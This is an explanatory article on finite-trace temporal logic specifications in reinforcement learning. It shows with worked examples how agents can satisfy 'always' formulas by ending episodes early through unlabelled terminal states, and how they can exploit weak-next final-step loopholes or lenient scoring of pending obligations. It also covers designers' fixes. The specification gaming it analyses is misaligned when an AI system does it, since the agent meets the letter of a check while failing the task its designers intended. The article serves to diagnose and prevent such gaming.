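# Ending the episode early to satisfy a temporal logic specification

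## What does a temporal logic formula say about an episode?

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for stating conditions on how events unfold over time, such as "never spill the load" or "reach the dock at some point". Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for specifying concurrent programs, treats time as a single sequence of steps. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, have adopted it to specify what a learner should do and to judge whether it did so. The learner usually acts in runs that end, called episodes, and it can sometimes influence the ending. For example, a robot might end an episode by driving off a ledge, after which it can't spill its load. Whether the robot has followed its instructions depends on the formula and on several conventions about the last step of an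 episode.

### Episodes, labels and traces

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment. At each step the agent chooses an action, and the environment moves from its current state to a new one, possibly with an element of chance. The agent also receives a reward, a number that the designer attaches to the step. The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses actions. An episode is one run from a start state to an end. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) uses episodes of a fixed length H, each consisting of a start state s₀, an action a₀, a state s₁, and so on up to a final state s_H. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, and learning is a search for the policy with the highest expected return.

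A state may be a set of coordinates or a camera image, and nothing in it need correspond directly to the word "spill". A labelling function closes the gap. For every state it gives the set of propositions, from a list the designer has fixed, that are true there. Take a robot that carries an open-topped pot of paint with a removable lid, and three propositions: *spill* (there is paint on the floor), *lid* (the lid is on) and *goal* (the robot is at the dock). Replacing each state of an episode by its label gives a trace, for instance

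{lid}, {lid}, {goal}, {}

Here the robot drives for two steps with the lid on, stands at the dock with the lid off at the third step, and has left the dock by the fourth, when none of the three propositions is true. A formula can refer to the environment only through the labels, as Bacchiani notes. For example, if the designer has no proposition for paint on the walls, no formula can forbid it.

### Why designers write formulas

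An ordinary reward function depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. Many requirements cover more than one step. *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Ansarifard, Mancanelli et al., 2026) gives the example "eventually reach the goal while always avoiding hazards". An agent fails this requirement if it briefly touches a hazard before reaching the goal, or if it stays safe but never arrives. A designer could give a reward of 10 for the goal and a penalty of 1 for each hazard, but an agent that maximises the total will then cross a hazard whenever going around it would lower the total by more than 1.

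The designer could instead let the reward depend on the whole history. In *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2019) write that doing this by hand is cumbersome and unintuitive, even when only finitely many histories deserve a reward. Their example is a party robot that must serve exactly one drink and one snack to every guest and no alcohol to minors. With a temporal formula, the designer describes the acceptable histories once and attaches a single reward to that description.

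The original LTL describes infinite traces, which suits an operating system that should never halt but not an episode. Bacchiani chose the finite-trace version, LTLf, because the episodes end at a fixed horizon. The standard account of LTLf is De Giacomo and Vardi's 2013 paper, *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*. They observed that work on planning and business processes had long applied LTL formulas to finite sequences with little discussion of what this changes. Checking whether any trace can satisfy a formula is also simpler for LTLf. An LTL algorithm must look for a cycle that could repeat forever, whereas an LTLf algorithm need only find one finite trace, as Li, Zhang and colleagues point out in *LTLf Satisfiability Checking* (2014).

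### Evaluating a formula by hand

LTLf formulas combine propositions with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "if … then" (→) and operators about time. The positions of a trace run from 0 to n, and a proposition holds at position i if it belongs to the label at that position. De Giacomo and Vardi define U ("until") directly and derive F ("eventually") and G ("always") from it. The definition of W ("weak until") follows *Live LTL Progress Tracking* (Brindise, Langbort and Ornik, 2026).

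- F φ holds at i if φ holds at some position j with i ≤ j ≤ n.
- G φ holds at i if φ holds at every position j with i ≤ j ≤ n.
- φ U ψ holds at i if ψ holds at some position j with i ≤ j ≤ n, and φ holds at every position k with i ≤ k < j.
- φ W ψ holds at i if φ U ψ holds at i, or G φ does.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at position 0. The logic also has two "next" operators, strong next (X!) and weak next (Xw), which differ only at the final step. For the paint robot's four-step trace the clauses give these values:

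| | Position 0 | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | {lid} | {lid} | {goal} | {} |
| G ¬spill | true | true | true | true |
| F goal | true | true | true | false |
| lid U goal | true | true | true | false |
| lid W goal | true | true | true | false |

In the table, *lid U goal* is true at a position if *goal* holds there or at some later position j, and *lid* holds at every position from the current one up to but not including j. At position 0 it is true with j = 2, because *goal* holds at position 2 and *lid* holds at positions 0 and 1. The lid may come off at position 2 itself. At position 3 the robot has left the dock and no later positions remain, so both *F goal* and *lid U goal* are false there. The trace still satisfies all four formulas, because satisfaction is judged at position 0.

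If the robot never moves and keeps the lid on, the trace is {lid} at all four steps. *F goal* and *lid U goal* are then false because *goal* never holds. *G ¬spill* is true, and *lid W goal* is also true because the lid stays on to the end and weak until doesn't require *goal* to ever hold.

Some formulas mean something different on finite traces than on infinite ones. On an infinite trace, *G F goal* ("always, eventually, the dock") requires the robot to keep returning to the dock forever. De Giacomo and Vardi show that on a finite trace it is true exactly when *goal* holds at the last position. The table shows why. At the last position, n, *F goal* holds only if the robot is at the dock, and if it is, *F goal* holds at every earlier position too. *F G goal* reduces to the same condition. The paint robot reached the dock but had left by the last position, so it satisfies neither formula.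 If it had stayed one step longer, it would have satisfied both.

### Safety and achievement

A safety formula is one whose violation can always be detected from a finite prefix of the run. The standard example is *G ¬spill*. Once a label contains *spill*, no continuation can satisfy the formula. Another example is *lid W goal*, which fails as soon as the lid is off and the robot has not yet been to the dock.

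By contrast, a formula that requires an achievement, such as *F goal* ("eventually goal"), becomes true when the robot reaches the goal and stays true afterwards. Until then, reaching the goal is a pending obligation, and the formula has not failed because the robot may still arrive. Under the LTLf clauses, it fails if the trace ends before the robot gets there. Many authors call such formulas "liveness" properties. De Giacomo and Vardi put the word in quotation marks and note that it does not fully fit, since theorists often define liveness properties as exactly those that no finite run can check.

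Until combines the two kinds: *lid U goal* is equivalent to *lid W goal* together with *F goal*. Other formulas create an obligation only after some trigger. Bacchiani's running example, on a grid of ice with holes in it called FrozenLake, is

F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G (act → F reset)

The last part means that if the agent ever steps on a square labelled *act*, it must reach a square labelled *reset* at that step or later. One eight-move path to the goal crosses *act* and then *reset*. Another eight-move path avoids *act*, so the requirement to reach *reset* never applies and the trace satisfies the formula.

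### From formula to monitor

Evaluating the clauses as written requires the whole trace. To track progress at each step, a learning program uses a monitor, which reads one label at a time and keeps track of what the formula still requires. Every LTLf formula has an equivalent deterministic finite automaton, which consists of a finite set of states with a start state, a rule that gives the next state from the current state and label, and a subset of states marked as accepting. The trace satisfies the formula exactly when the automaton is in an accepting state after the last label.

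For *G ¬spill* and *F goal* two states each are enough. De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces*, distinguish four verdicts that a monitor can return during a run. A formula is temporarily true if the trace so far satisfies it but some continuation would break it, and temporarily false if the trace so far does not satisfy it but some continuation would. It is permanently true or permanently false if no continuation can change the verdict. The four states of the two small monitors happen to cover all four cases:

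| Formula | Monitor state | Leaves this state when | Accepting | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G ¬spill | clean (start) | the label contains *spill*: go to spilt | yes | temporarily true |
| G ¬spill | spilt | never | no | permanently false |
| F goal | waiting (start) | the label contains *goal*: go to reached | no | temporarily false |
| F goal | reached | never | yes | permanently true |

On the trace {lid}, {lid}, {goal}, {}, the monitor for *G ¬spill* stays in "clean", while the monitor for *F goal* goes through "waiting", "waiting", "reached", "reached". A monitor for *G ¬spill ∧ F goal* runs both at once and accepts only when both accept. On this trace, its verdict is temporarily false until the robot reaches the goal and temporarily true afterwards. The verdict can't become permanently true while the run continues, because a spill is still possible and would make it permanently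 false.

A verdict also becomes final when the run ends, since no continuation is left. De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues call this case trivial, and it is for a business process that ends when its work is complete, but it matters a good deal for a learning agent. Brindise and colleagues' algorithm marks each part of a formula as true, false or still open. It updates "until" and "weak until" by the same rules throughout an episode, except in a last update after the final step, when an entry that is still open can become false for "until" and true for "weak until".

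### From monitor to reward

To learn from a monitor, the agent needs access to the monitor's state. The paint robot should behave differently in the same corridor depending on whether it has already been to the dock, and it can't tell this from its position alone. The usual construction is a product environment, in which each state is a pair (s, q) of a state s of the original environment and a state q of the monitor. When the agent acts, the environment moves from s to some s′, and the monitor moves from q to the state that its rule gives for the label of s′. Bacchiani stresses that the monitor must process the label of the state the agent enters, not the state it leaves. Otherwise, the monitor never receives the label of the final state, and a spill on the last step goes unrecorded.

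In the product, the reward can again depend on a single step, because q summarises the relevant history. De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues give a fixed reward whenever a step leads to an accepting monitor state. They build on a proof that the product problem is equivalent to the original one with its history-dependent reward, so standard learning algorithms apply to it unchanged. Under their basic scheme, the robot would receive the reward for *G ¬spill* at every step until it spills something. For episodic tasks, they add a proposition, *Done*, which is true when the environment has reached its final configuration, so that a formula can restrict the reward to the end of the episode. Each new episode then starts a new trace.

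Bacchiani's version gives a reward once, at the last step, if the finished trace satisfies the formula. If that reward is 1 and there are no others, a policy's expected return equals its satisfaction probability, the chance that a run of the policy satisfies the formula, so maximising one maximises the other. Suppose a fast driving style always brings the paint robot to the dock but spills in 10 episodes out of 100, while a slow style never spills but runs out of time in 20. For *G ¬spill ∧ F goal*, the satisfaction probabilities are 0.9 for the fast style and 0.8 for the slow one, so the fast style is better. For *G ¬spill* alone, they are 0.9 and 1, and a robot that never leaves its starting place also scores 1.

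A high satisfaction probability therefore shows only that the traces meet the formula. In the FrozenLake example, both eight-move paths have a satisfaction probability of 1 and the same return on the original task, although only one ever triggers the rule about resetting. An agent can thus satisfy a conditional requirement by avoiding the condition. To address this, Bacchiani proposes also auditing how each part of the formula came to hold.

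In Bacchiani's environments every episode lasts exactly H steps, so no policy can change how many positions the clauses range over. Many other environments have terminal states, from which no further step is possible, and the agent's own actions can lead into them. Ending in such a state is part of the task and is called termination, as distinct from truncation, where an outside time limit cuts off the run. The last position n then depends on what the agent does. If the agent ends the episode sooner, there are fewer positions at which *G ¬spill* can fail and fewer at which *F goal* can come true, and the monitor's temporary verdict becomes final at that earlier step.

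## How can ending an episode satisfy a specification?

An agent can satisfy a specification by ending its episode when three conditions hold together:

1. The agent can cause the end, because some of its own actions lead to a terminal state.
2. The verdict on the formula depends only on the run up to that end.
3. The ending state carries no label that the formula forbids.

None of these looks like a mistake on its own, and a designer can bring all of them about without noticing.

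### A corridor and a stairwell

In an invented example, a robot has to carry an open pot of paint along a corridor to a dock. The crossing takes ten steps, and at each step the robot independently has a 0.05 probability of spilling some paint. The episode ends if the robot drives into an open stairwell beside the start. The designer never expected the robot to go there, so the stairwell has no label. The fall surely empties the pot, but the proposition *spill* covers only paint on the corridor floor.

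A clean crossing produces ten empty labels, for positions 0 to 9, and then {goal}. Falling produces {}, {}: one label for the start and one for the stairwell. The satisfaction probabilities are:

| Policy | G ¬spill | G ¬spill ∧ F goal |
|---|---|---|
| Cross the corridor | 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60 | 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60 |
| Fall down the stairwell | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the designer gives a reward of 1 at the end of the episode if the trace satisfies *G ¬spill*, and 0 otherwise. The expected return is then 0.60 for crossing and 1 for falling, so an optimal learner will fall. A steadier robot with a spill probability of 0.001 per step would satisfy the formula with probability 0.99 by crossing, but falling down the stairwell would still be the better choice. The same is true for any spill risk above zero, although a learner may have trouble noticing a difference of 0.01.

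Adding *F goal* reverses the order. The falling robot never reaches the dock, so *goal* never holds in its trace {}, {} and the whole formula is false. Crossing still scores 0.60, because a robot that doesn't spill always arrives.

### How ordinary set-ups meet the conditions

Whether an agent can end an episode early depends on the environment. In ColourBomb, the grid world that Ansarifard and colleagues use, entering a goal cell or a bomb cell ends the episode. An agent can cut its run short by entering a bomb cell, but this violates *G ¬bomb* because the trace's final label contains *bomb*. The only quick way to end a run without violating the formula is to reach a goal, which is what the designer wants anyway. Labelling the stairwell *spill* would protect the corridor example in the same way.

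When runs are finite, the standard convention is that the verdict depends on the run up to its end. *Model Checking Strategies from Synthesis Over Finite Traces* (Bansal, Li and colleagues, 2023) defines this convention for systems that terminate, such as a program that computes a result and exits. An execution is a sequence of states from the initial state to a terminal state, and it satisfies an LTLf formula exactly when its sequence of labels, including the terminal state's label, does. The definition does not depend on why the system stopped. If the corridor is such a system and the stairwell is one of its terminal states, falling is a legitimate execution that satisfies *G ¬spill*.

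Synthesis automatically constructs a strategy that satisfies a formula whatever the environment does. In the version with terminal states that Bansal and colleagues describe, the constructed machine ends the play by reaching a terminal state, and it must guarantee that the play so far satisfies the formula. For *G ¬spill*, a machine that stops after one clean step is a correct solution. A designer who wants the paint delivered has to include the delivery in the formula.

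Reinforcement learning code often uses the same convention. *Generalizing LTL Instructions via Future Dependent Options* (2022) describes an agent that learns to follow many different LTL instructions. Its episodes end when the agent completes the task, falsifies the formula, reaches a terminal state or runs out of steps. If formulas are read over infinite runs, no finite run can confirm an instruction such as "always avoid the lake". The training scheme therefore counts the instruction as satisfied, and gives a positive reward, if the agent has not entered the lake by the end of the episode. The explanation given for this rule is about episodes that reach the maximum length, which an agent would do only after staying out of the lake for a long time. But terminal states also end episodes, so if an environment had an unlabelled terminal state next to the start, the rule as worded would reward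 the agent for going straight there.

The next episode starts a new trace, so the robot's fall can't count against it there. A physical robot that falls down a stairwell, however, may be unable to start another episode.

The label of the ending state needs the most care. An empty label satisfies *G ¬spill* because it does not contain *spill*, but it violates *G lid*, which requires *lid* at every position. A robot that falls into the unlabelled stairwell with its lid on produces the trace {lid}, {}, and *G lid* is false at the last position. "Never spill" and "keep the lid on" may describe the same driving in the corridor but give different results when the episode ends in an unlabelled state. Requiring a proposition that is true only while things are in order gives some protection against endings that nobody thought of.

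A programming error can remove that protection. Bacchiani warns against having the monitor read the label of the state the agent leaves. With this error, even a bomb cell works like the stairwell, because the run ends there and no label containing *bomb* enters the trace.

### Why shortening a run never hurts an "always"

The corridor example is one case of a general fact about *G*. Let φ be a state condition, meaning a combination of propositions using "not", "and" and "or" but no temporal operators. If a trace satisfies *G φ*, then every non-empty prefix of it does too.

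To prove this, write the trace as σ₀, σ₁, …, σₙ and take the prefix that stops at σₘ, for any m from 0 to n. By the clause for *G*, φ holds at every position of the trace. Whether φ holds at position i depends only on the label σᵢ, and the prefix has the same labels as the trace at positions 0 to m. So φ holds at every position of the prefix, and by the same clause the prefix satisfies *G φ*.

The prefix must be non-empty because LTLf formulas apply only to traces of non-zero length, as Bansal and colleagues point out. The trace therefore always includes the label of the agent's start state. If there is paint on the floor at position 0, *G ¬spill* is false no matter when the episode ends. The shortest trace has one position, where *G p* and *F p* both mean that *p* holds.

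An agent that ends its run by entering a terminal state adds one more label. The argument still works if φ holds for that label, because the shortened run then satisfies φ at the new position as well as the old ones. Suppose we change any policy so that the agent follows it for m steps and then leaves through such an exit. Every run that satisfied *G φ* under the original policy still does, and runs whose first violation came after step m now satisfy it too. The probability of satisfying *G φ* can therefore rise but can't fall.

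Suppose the corridor has a stairwell beside every cell, and the robot can drive into one without risking a spill in the corridor. A robot that leaves after m steps satisfies *G ¬spill* with probability 0.95ᵐ. This probability is 0.95 after one step, 0.77 after five and 0.60 after all ten, so the robot maximizes it by leaving before the first step.

The result covers more than *G* with a state condition. *A first-order logic characterization of safety and co-safety languages* (2022) proves a mirror-image lemma about co-safety formulas, which require something to be achieved. These formulas, of which *F goal* is the simplest, are built from propositions and their negations with "and", "or", strong next and until. If a finite trace satisfies one, so does every longer trace that begins with it.

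The statement about shortening follows by negation. If a formula is built from propositions and their negations with "and", "or", weak next, *G* and *W*, its negation is equivalent to a formula the lemma covers. If a non-empty prefix violated the original formula, it would satisfy the negation, and by the lemma so would the full trace. The full trace would then violate the original formula. So if the full trace satisfies the original formula, every non-empty prefix does too. This includes formulas such as *¬spill W goal*. It excludes formulas with strong next, which can become false when the trace is shortened because strong next is false at the last step.

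Ending the episode early can violate even a formula that begins with *G*, if the condition inside *G* contains an "eventually" (*F*). Let *served* mean that the robot has just carried out a request. The trace {request}, {served} satisfies *G (request → F served)*, but its prefix {request} doesn't, because the episode ends before the robot carries out the request.

### Formula by formula

Three short runs show the effect of ending an episode early. In all of them, the robot never spills and never reaches the dock, and the ending state has an empty label. The first run ends at once, with the trace {}, {}. The second lasts a little longer but ends before anyone makes a request, with the trace {}, {}, {}, {}. In the third, a request arrives and the run ends before the robot has served it, with the trace {}, {request}, {}, {}. The verdicts follow the ordinary finite reading.

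| Formula | Ends at once | Ends before a request | Ends with a request pending | What a longer run could still change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G p, with p = ¬spill | true | true | true | a spill would make it false |
| F p, with p = goal | false | false | false | reaching the dock would make it true |
| p U q, with p = ¬spill, q = goal | false | false | false | reaching the dock before any spill would make it true |
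| p W q, with p = ¬spill, q = goal | true | true | true | a spill before reaching the dock would make it false |
| G (request → F served) | true | true | false | an unserved request would make a true verdict false; serving the pending one would make a false verdict true |

Continuing an episode can violate *G p* or *p W q* but cannot help satisfy them, so the agent can do no better than to end it early. The agent can satisfy *F p* or *p U q* only if the episode runs long enough for *p* or *q*, respectively, to occur.

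Whether leaving early satisfies the response formula in the last row depends on when the agent leaves. The formula is true if the agent leaves before any request arrives, but once a request is pending, leaving makes it false, so the agent does better to stay and serve the request. Suppose that a shift brings three requests and that the robot serves each one with probability 0.95. Working the shift satisfies the formula with probability 0.95³, about 0.86, while leaving before the first request satisfies it with probability 1, even though the robot then serves no requests.

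Agents can also reach the same result without ending the episode. In one of Bacchiani's tests, a taxi has to pick up and drop off a passenger, and if it ever enters a maintenance-warning situation, it must later visit the maintenance location. Episodes run for 22 steps. Bacchiani trained agents under three reward schemes, with five training runs for each. All three schemes produced agents that completed the passenger task and avoided the warning, so they never had to visit the maintenance location. That behaviour is acceptable and may be what a taxi company wants, but it doesn't show what the agents would do after a warning.

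No finite run can satisfy some sets of response formulas. De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali, in *Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces*, give an example with two events, a and b, which can be read as inspecting the east gate and inspecting the west gate. The requirements are that a happens at some point, that every a is followed by a b, that every b is followed by an a, and that the two never happen together. An infinite run can satisfy these requirements by alternating the inspections forever, but in a finite run the last inspection is never followed by the other.

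If we drop the requirement that a happens at some point, the finite runs that satisfy the rest are exactly those with no inspections. A guard judged on a finite shift could then satisfy the formula only by leaving or sitting down before inspecting anything, though the designer presumably wanted a patrol.

An uneventful run satisfies many requirements used in practice. The same paper lists eighteen constraint patterns from DECLARE, a language that describes business processes by rules about which tasks may or must occur. Checked against the LTLf clauses, fourteen of the eighteen hold on any run of two or more steps in which neither of the tasks named in the pattern occurs. The exceptions are the three patterns that require some task to occur and one pattern with a "next" operator. Many of the fourteen are rules about order, such as "no b before a", written *¬b W a*. These rules were meant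 to apply alongside others that specify what the process must achieve, and a process that does nothing and closes satisfies them when they apply alone.

Bacchiani's audit, which checks how each part of a formula came to hold, detects some of these cases. It tests whether a successful trace would still satisfy the formula if the promised event were impossible. If *served* is impossible, the response formula becomes *G ¬request*. A run that ends before any request still satisfies this formula, so the audit classifies the promise as idle.

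The same test does not help with the stairwell. For *G ¬spill*, the harder version of the formula replaces *spill* with "true", and no trace can satisfy it. The trace {}, {} satisfies the original and fails the harder version, so by the test's definition the prohibition mattered on that run. In a sense it did, since spilling would have made the robot fail. But the test does not detect that the robot avoided spilling by ending the run after two positions.

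### Discharging an obligation and escaping one

An agent can exploit early termination in two ways that are easy to confuse. It can satisfy an "always" requirement by ending the run while the condition still holds, because no positions remain at which the condition could fail. It can also try to avoid an "eventually" requirement by ending the run before meeting it, which helps the agent only if the omission goes unpenalized.

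Under the ordinary finite-trace semantics, ending an episode early can satisfy an "always" requirement that has held so far, because the requirement doesn't apply after the episode ends. De Giacomo and colleagues remark that a formula requiring task a at every step stops requiring it when the trace ends. Ending early doesn't help with an "eventually" requirement, which is violated if it hasn't been met by the end of the episode.

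DECLARE's own software uses this difference to decide when a process may end. It marks a constraint as pending if the trace so far does not satisfy it, and lets the process end only if the trace satisfies every constraint. An unmet "eventually" therefore blocks the ending, while an "always" that has held so far does not. The corridor has no such check, so the robot can take the stairwell with requirements unmet, and the finite reading can only be used to identify the failure afterwards.

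Escaping therefore also requires a scoring convention that excuses obligations still pending when the run ends. Suppose the robot must satisfy *G ¬spill ∧ F goal*, and the training code applies a penalty only at the moment when the formula becomes permanently false. A spill triggers the penalty. Falling doesn't, because the robot could still have reached the dock while the run lasted, and the code makes no check after the last step. The falling robot is then never penalized, while the crossing robot is penalized with probability 0.40. The same thing happens if the designer applies the weak view of a cut-off run, in which an undecided formula counts as true, to runs that the robot itself cut off. In both cases the formula is false under LTLf, and the robot escapes only because of the scoring convention.

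The two cases need different fixes. If a robot ends the episode to satisfy an "always" requirement, the code may be applying the formula exactly as written, so the designer has to change the formula, the labels or the environment. If it ends the episode to avoid an "eventually" requirement, the formula may be fine, and the designer needs to check the code that handles the last step.

Adding an "eventually" may also only postpone the incentive to satisfy an "always" by ending the episode early. Suppose the corridor episode no longer stops at the dock. The robot must wait there until a time limit at step 20, and it still spills with probability 0.05 at each step because people keep bumping into it. Crossing and then waiting satisfies *G ¬spill ∧ F goal* with probability 0.95²⁰, about 0.36. If there is a second unlabelled stairwell beside the dock, the robot can cross, touch the dock and fall,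 which satisfies the formula with probability 0.60. It has already met the "eventually" by then, so ending the episode only removes later chances to spill.

In ColourBomb, goals are terminal, so the run ends on success. Ansarifard and colleagues use this to simplify their formula from *G ¬bomb ∧ F goal* to *¬bomb U goal*, assuming that a goal is never a bomb and that the trace stops when the agent reaches a goal. Without the second assumption, the two formulas differ. The trace {}, {goal}, {bomb} satisfies the until formula, which requires nothing after the goal, but violates the original. When the episode does end at the goal, no bomb can follow, so *G ¬bomb* holds if the agent has avoided bombs until then. This is acceptable because the designer chose that ending.

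### Standing still

A robot can also keep *G ¬spill* true by parking at the start and waiting for the time limit. Like falling down the stairwell, this produces a trace with no spills and no delivery. But the parked robot's run has its full length, and the formula is checked at every position. It holds because a parked robot doesn't spill anything.

If only driving can spill the paint, parking satisfies the formula as well as falling does. But if people bump into the robot wherever it stands and cause a spill with probability 0.05 at each step, parking for 50 steps satisfies the formula with probability 0.95⁵⁰, about 0.08, while falling at the first step still satisfies it with probability 1. When dangers such as a pursuer or a leak can come to the agent, ending the episode early helps it satisfy the formula, and standing still may not help at all.

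Ansarifard and colleagues trained two kinds of sequence model, which learn from recorded runs to predict the next action, and added a training term that favours satisfying a formula. For one of them, the Trajectory Transformer, the best result on *G ¬bomb* was a satisfaction rate of 0.499 with a goal rate of only 0.027, so at least 47 per cent of its runs satisfied the formula without reaching a goal. Only goals and bombs end an episode in ColourBomb, so those runs avoided both for the whole episode, and none satisfied the formula by ending early. The published rates are not enough to tell whether the agent stood still or wandered about, and because the models learned from recorded runs, poor navigation is as likely an explanation as caution.

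The same behaviour scores much lower when the formula includes the goal. In ColourBomb, entering a bomb ends the run, so an agent that reaches a goal can't have entered a bomb earlier. The satisfaction rate for *G ¬bomb ∧ F goal* is therefore just the goal rate, and the model that scored 0.499 on the safety formula would score 0.027 on the combined one. Training directly on the combined formula raised the rate only to 0.047, from 0.018 without the added term, so the model still rarely reached a goal.

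The other model, the Decision Transformer, showed the same pattern at one setting but not at another. With a weight of 0.6 on the formula term, it satisfied *G ¬bomb* on every run and never reached a goal. With a weight of 0.8, it satisfied the formula and reached a goal every time. Both agents have perfect satisfaction scores, so a designer who looked only at satisfaction would have no reason to prefer the one that reaches a goal.

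A designer can tell whether the agent has learned to park or to fall by recording each episode's length next to its verdict. A parked robot's episodes last until the time limit, while a falling robot's end after a step or two. Adding an "eventually" requirement to the formula makes both behaviours fail under the ordinary finite-trace semantics, but changing how the code treats terminal states can affect only the robot that falls.

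## What do strong next and weak next change at the last step?

Some rules concern a single step, such as "if the robot opens a door, it must shut it at the next step". LTL has an operator for this called next, which most authors write as X. On an infinite trace, *X φ* holds at position i if φ holds at position i + 1, and there is always a position i + 1. A finite trace has a last position n with nothing after it, so this definition gives no answer there. LTLf therefore has two next operators, which treat the missing step in opposite ways:

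- X! φ (strong next) holds at i if i < n and φ holds at i + 1.
- Xw φ (weak next) holds at i if i = n, or if φ holds at i + 1.

Strong next (*X!*) and weak next (*Xw*) agree at every position before the last. At the last position, *X! φ* is false and *Xw φ* is true for every φ, so *X! true* is false there and *Xw false* is true.

### The last step as a formula

The formula *X! true* means only that there is a next step. Its negation holds at the last position and nowhere else, so De Giacomo and Vardi use it as a definition: last ≡ ¬X! true. On an infinite trace, *last* is false everywhere. Two further equivalences connect the operators:

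- Xw φ ≡ ¬X! ¬φ
- Xw φ ≡ last ∨ X! φ

Both equivalences can be checked first before the last position and then at it. Before the last position, *X! ¬φ* holds exactly when φ is false at the next step, so its negation holds exactly when φ is true there, as *Xw φ* requires. At the last position, *X! ¬φ* is false because there is no next step, so its negation and *Xw φ* are both true. In the second equivalence, *last* is false before the last position, which leaves *X! φ*, and true at the last position, which makes the whole right side true. *SAT-based Explicit LTLf Satisfiability Checking* (Li, Rozier and colleagues, 2018) uses a version of this equivalence in a program that searches for a trace satisfying a formula. The program replaces every weak next with "this is the last state, or strong next", so it has to handle only one next operator.

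On infinite traces, strong and weak next coincide, and negation can move through them, so ¬X φ ≡ X ¬φ. This equivalence fails on finite traces. *Injecting Finiteness to Prove Completeness for Finite Linear Temporal Logic* (Campbell and Greenberg, 2021) gives a counterexample using strong next, written X!. The formula ¬X! true holds at the last step of a trace, while X! ¬true holds nowhere.

The two operators also explain why "always" and "eventually" fare differently when a run ends. Each is equivalent to a condition on the present step combined with a condition on the rest of the run:

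- G φ ≡ φ ∧ Xw G φ
- F φ ≡ φ ∨ X! F φ

At the last position, *Xw G φ* is true, so "always" requires only that φ holds now. *X! F φ* is false there, so "eventually" fails unless φ holds now. If the operators were swapped, no finite trace could satisfy "always", because it would require a next step at every position. The agent could also satisfy "eventually" by reaching the last position without φ ever holding.

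### What each operator lets through

Suppose the robot's job is to test a door by opening it and then shutting it. Let *door* mean that the robot has just opened a door, and let *shut* mean that it has just shut that door. The building has ordinary doors and an exit door, and opening the exit door ends the episode. Shutting an ordinary door fails one time in ten.

With weak next, the specification is *F door ∧ G (door → Xw shut)*. A robot that tests an ordinary door satisfies it with probability 0.9. A robot that opens the exit door produces the trace {}, {door}. At position 1, *door* holds and *Xw shut* is true because there is no next step, so this robot satisfies the specification with probability 1 and leaves the door open. This is the final-step loophole, in which the agent triggers an obligation on its final step and never has to meet it.

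Strong next closes the loophole. The trace {}, {door} does not satisfy *F door ∧ G (door → X! shut)*, so the ordinary door is the better choice. But strong next also makes the formula false on some runs that the agent did not end. Suppose a second robot opens a door every five steps and always shuts it at the next step, until a time limit stops the run. If the limit is equally likely to fall at any point in the five-step cycle, one run in five stops just after a door has opened. The robot therefore satisfies the formula with probability only 0.8, even though it never makes a mistake.

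A published formula has the same weakness. In a grid world with bombs, Bacchiani uses the rule *G (bomb_streak_3 → X! ¬bomb_contact)*, which forbids further contact on the step after a dangerous streak. If the streak reaches its limit on the last step of the episode, the rule is false even though no further contact occurred. With *Xw ¬bomb_contact*, the same run would satisfy the rule.

The values of strong next (X!) and weak next (Xw) don't depend on whether the robot or a clock ended the run, because the trace {}, {door} is the same in both cases. Choosing X! or Xw also determines only how that one operator is evaluated at the last step, whereas the weak, neutral and strong views of a cut-off run apply to the whole formula.

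A designer might instead try to forbid ending the episode by requiring that there always be a next step, *G X! true*. Every infinite trace satisfies this formula, but no finite trace does, because *X! true* is false at the last position. *First-order Temporal Logic on Finite Traces* (Artale, Mazzullo and Ozaki, 2022) uses a formula with the same meaning to show that a formula can be trivially true on infinite traces but not on finite ones. In training, a reward for satisfying *G X! true* would be zero in every episode, so the agent would learn nothing from it. The weak version, *G Xw true*, holds on every trace, so it doesn't forbid ending.

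Ordinary rules can contain the same impossible requirement less obviously. *LeanLTL* (Vin and Miller, 2025), a library for the proof assistant Lean, includes an example with two traffic lights at an intersection. One rule requires that if light 1 is green and no cars are waiting there, it turns red at the next step. Another requires that if light 1 is green and cars are waiting there, it stays green at the next step. Both rules use strong next, and together they apply whenever light 1 is green, so no finite trace that ends with light 1 green can satisfy them. This causes no problem in the example, where the lights run forever, but it would for anyone who reused the rules for episodes.

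### A valve that must stay closed

Bacchiani's audit of trained agents includes a water tank whose controller opens and closes a valve. To prevent very brief switches, the specification contains this rule:

G ((open ∧ X! closed) → (X! X! closed ∧ X! X! X! closed))

If the valve is open now and closed at the next position, it must also be closed at the two positions after that. The same rule applies with open and closed swapped.

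If the controller closes the valve on its final step, the trace is {open}, {open}, {closed}. The left side of the implication is true only at position 1, where the valve is open and about to close. The right side then refers to positions 3 and 4, which do not exist. With strong next, *X! X! closed* holds at position 1 only if *X! closed* holds at position 2. Position 2 is the last position, so *X! closed* is false there and the whole rule is false. With weak next on the right side, *Xw closed* is true at position 2 because no position follows it, so *Xw Xw closed* holds at position 1. The formula with three weak nexts holds for the same reason, and the rule is true.

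The left side also contains a next operator, so there are four ways to write the rule. The last column of the table gives the verdict on a run that ends with the valve still open.

| Next on the left | Next on the right | {open}, {open}, {closed} | {open}, {open} |
|---|---|---|---|
| strong | strong | false | true |
| strong | weak | true | true |
| weak | strong | false | false |
| weak | weak | true | true |

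If every next is strong, as in Bacchiani's version, the valve must not close at either of the last two positions. Episodes in that set-up have a fixed length and a policy can depend on the step number, so it can avoid late switches. The agents trained on the formula satisfied it in nearly every run.

With weak next on the right, a switch at the final position requires nothing further of the controller, and a switch one position earlier requires one more closed step instead of two. The controller can take advantage of this without a terminal state if it knows when the episode ends. If it could also end the episode itself, it could make any switch the final one. Weak next removes the requirement only at positions past the end of the trace. The trace {open}, {closed}, {open} breaks the rule under either operator because the valve reopens during the run.

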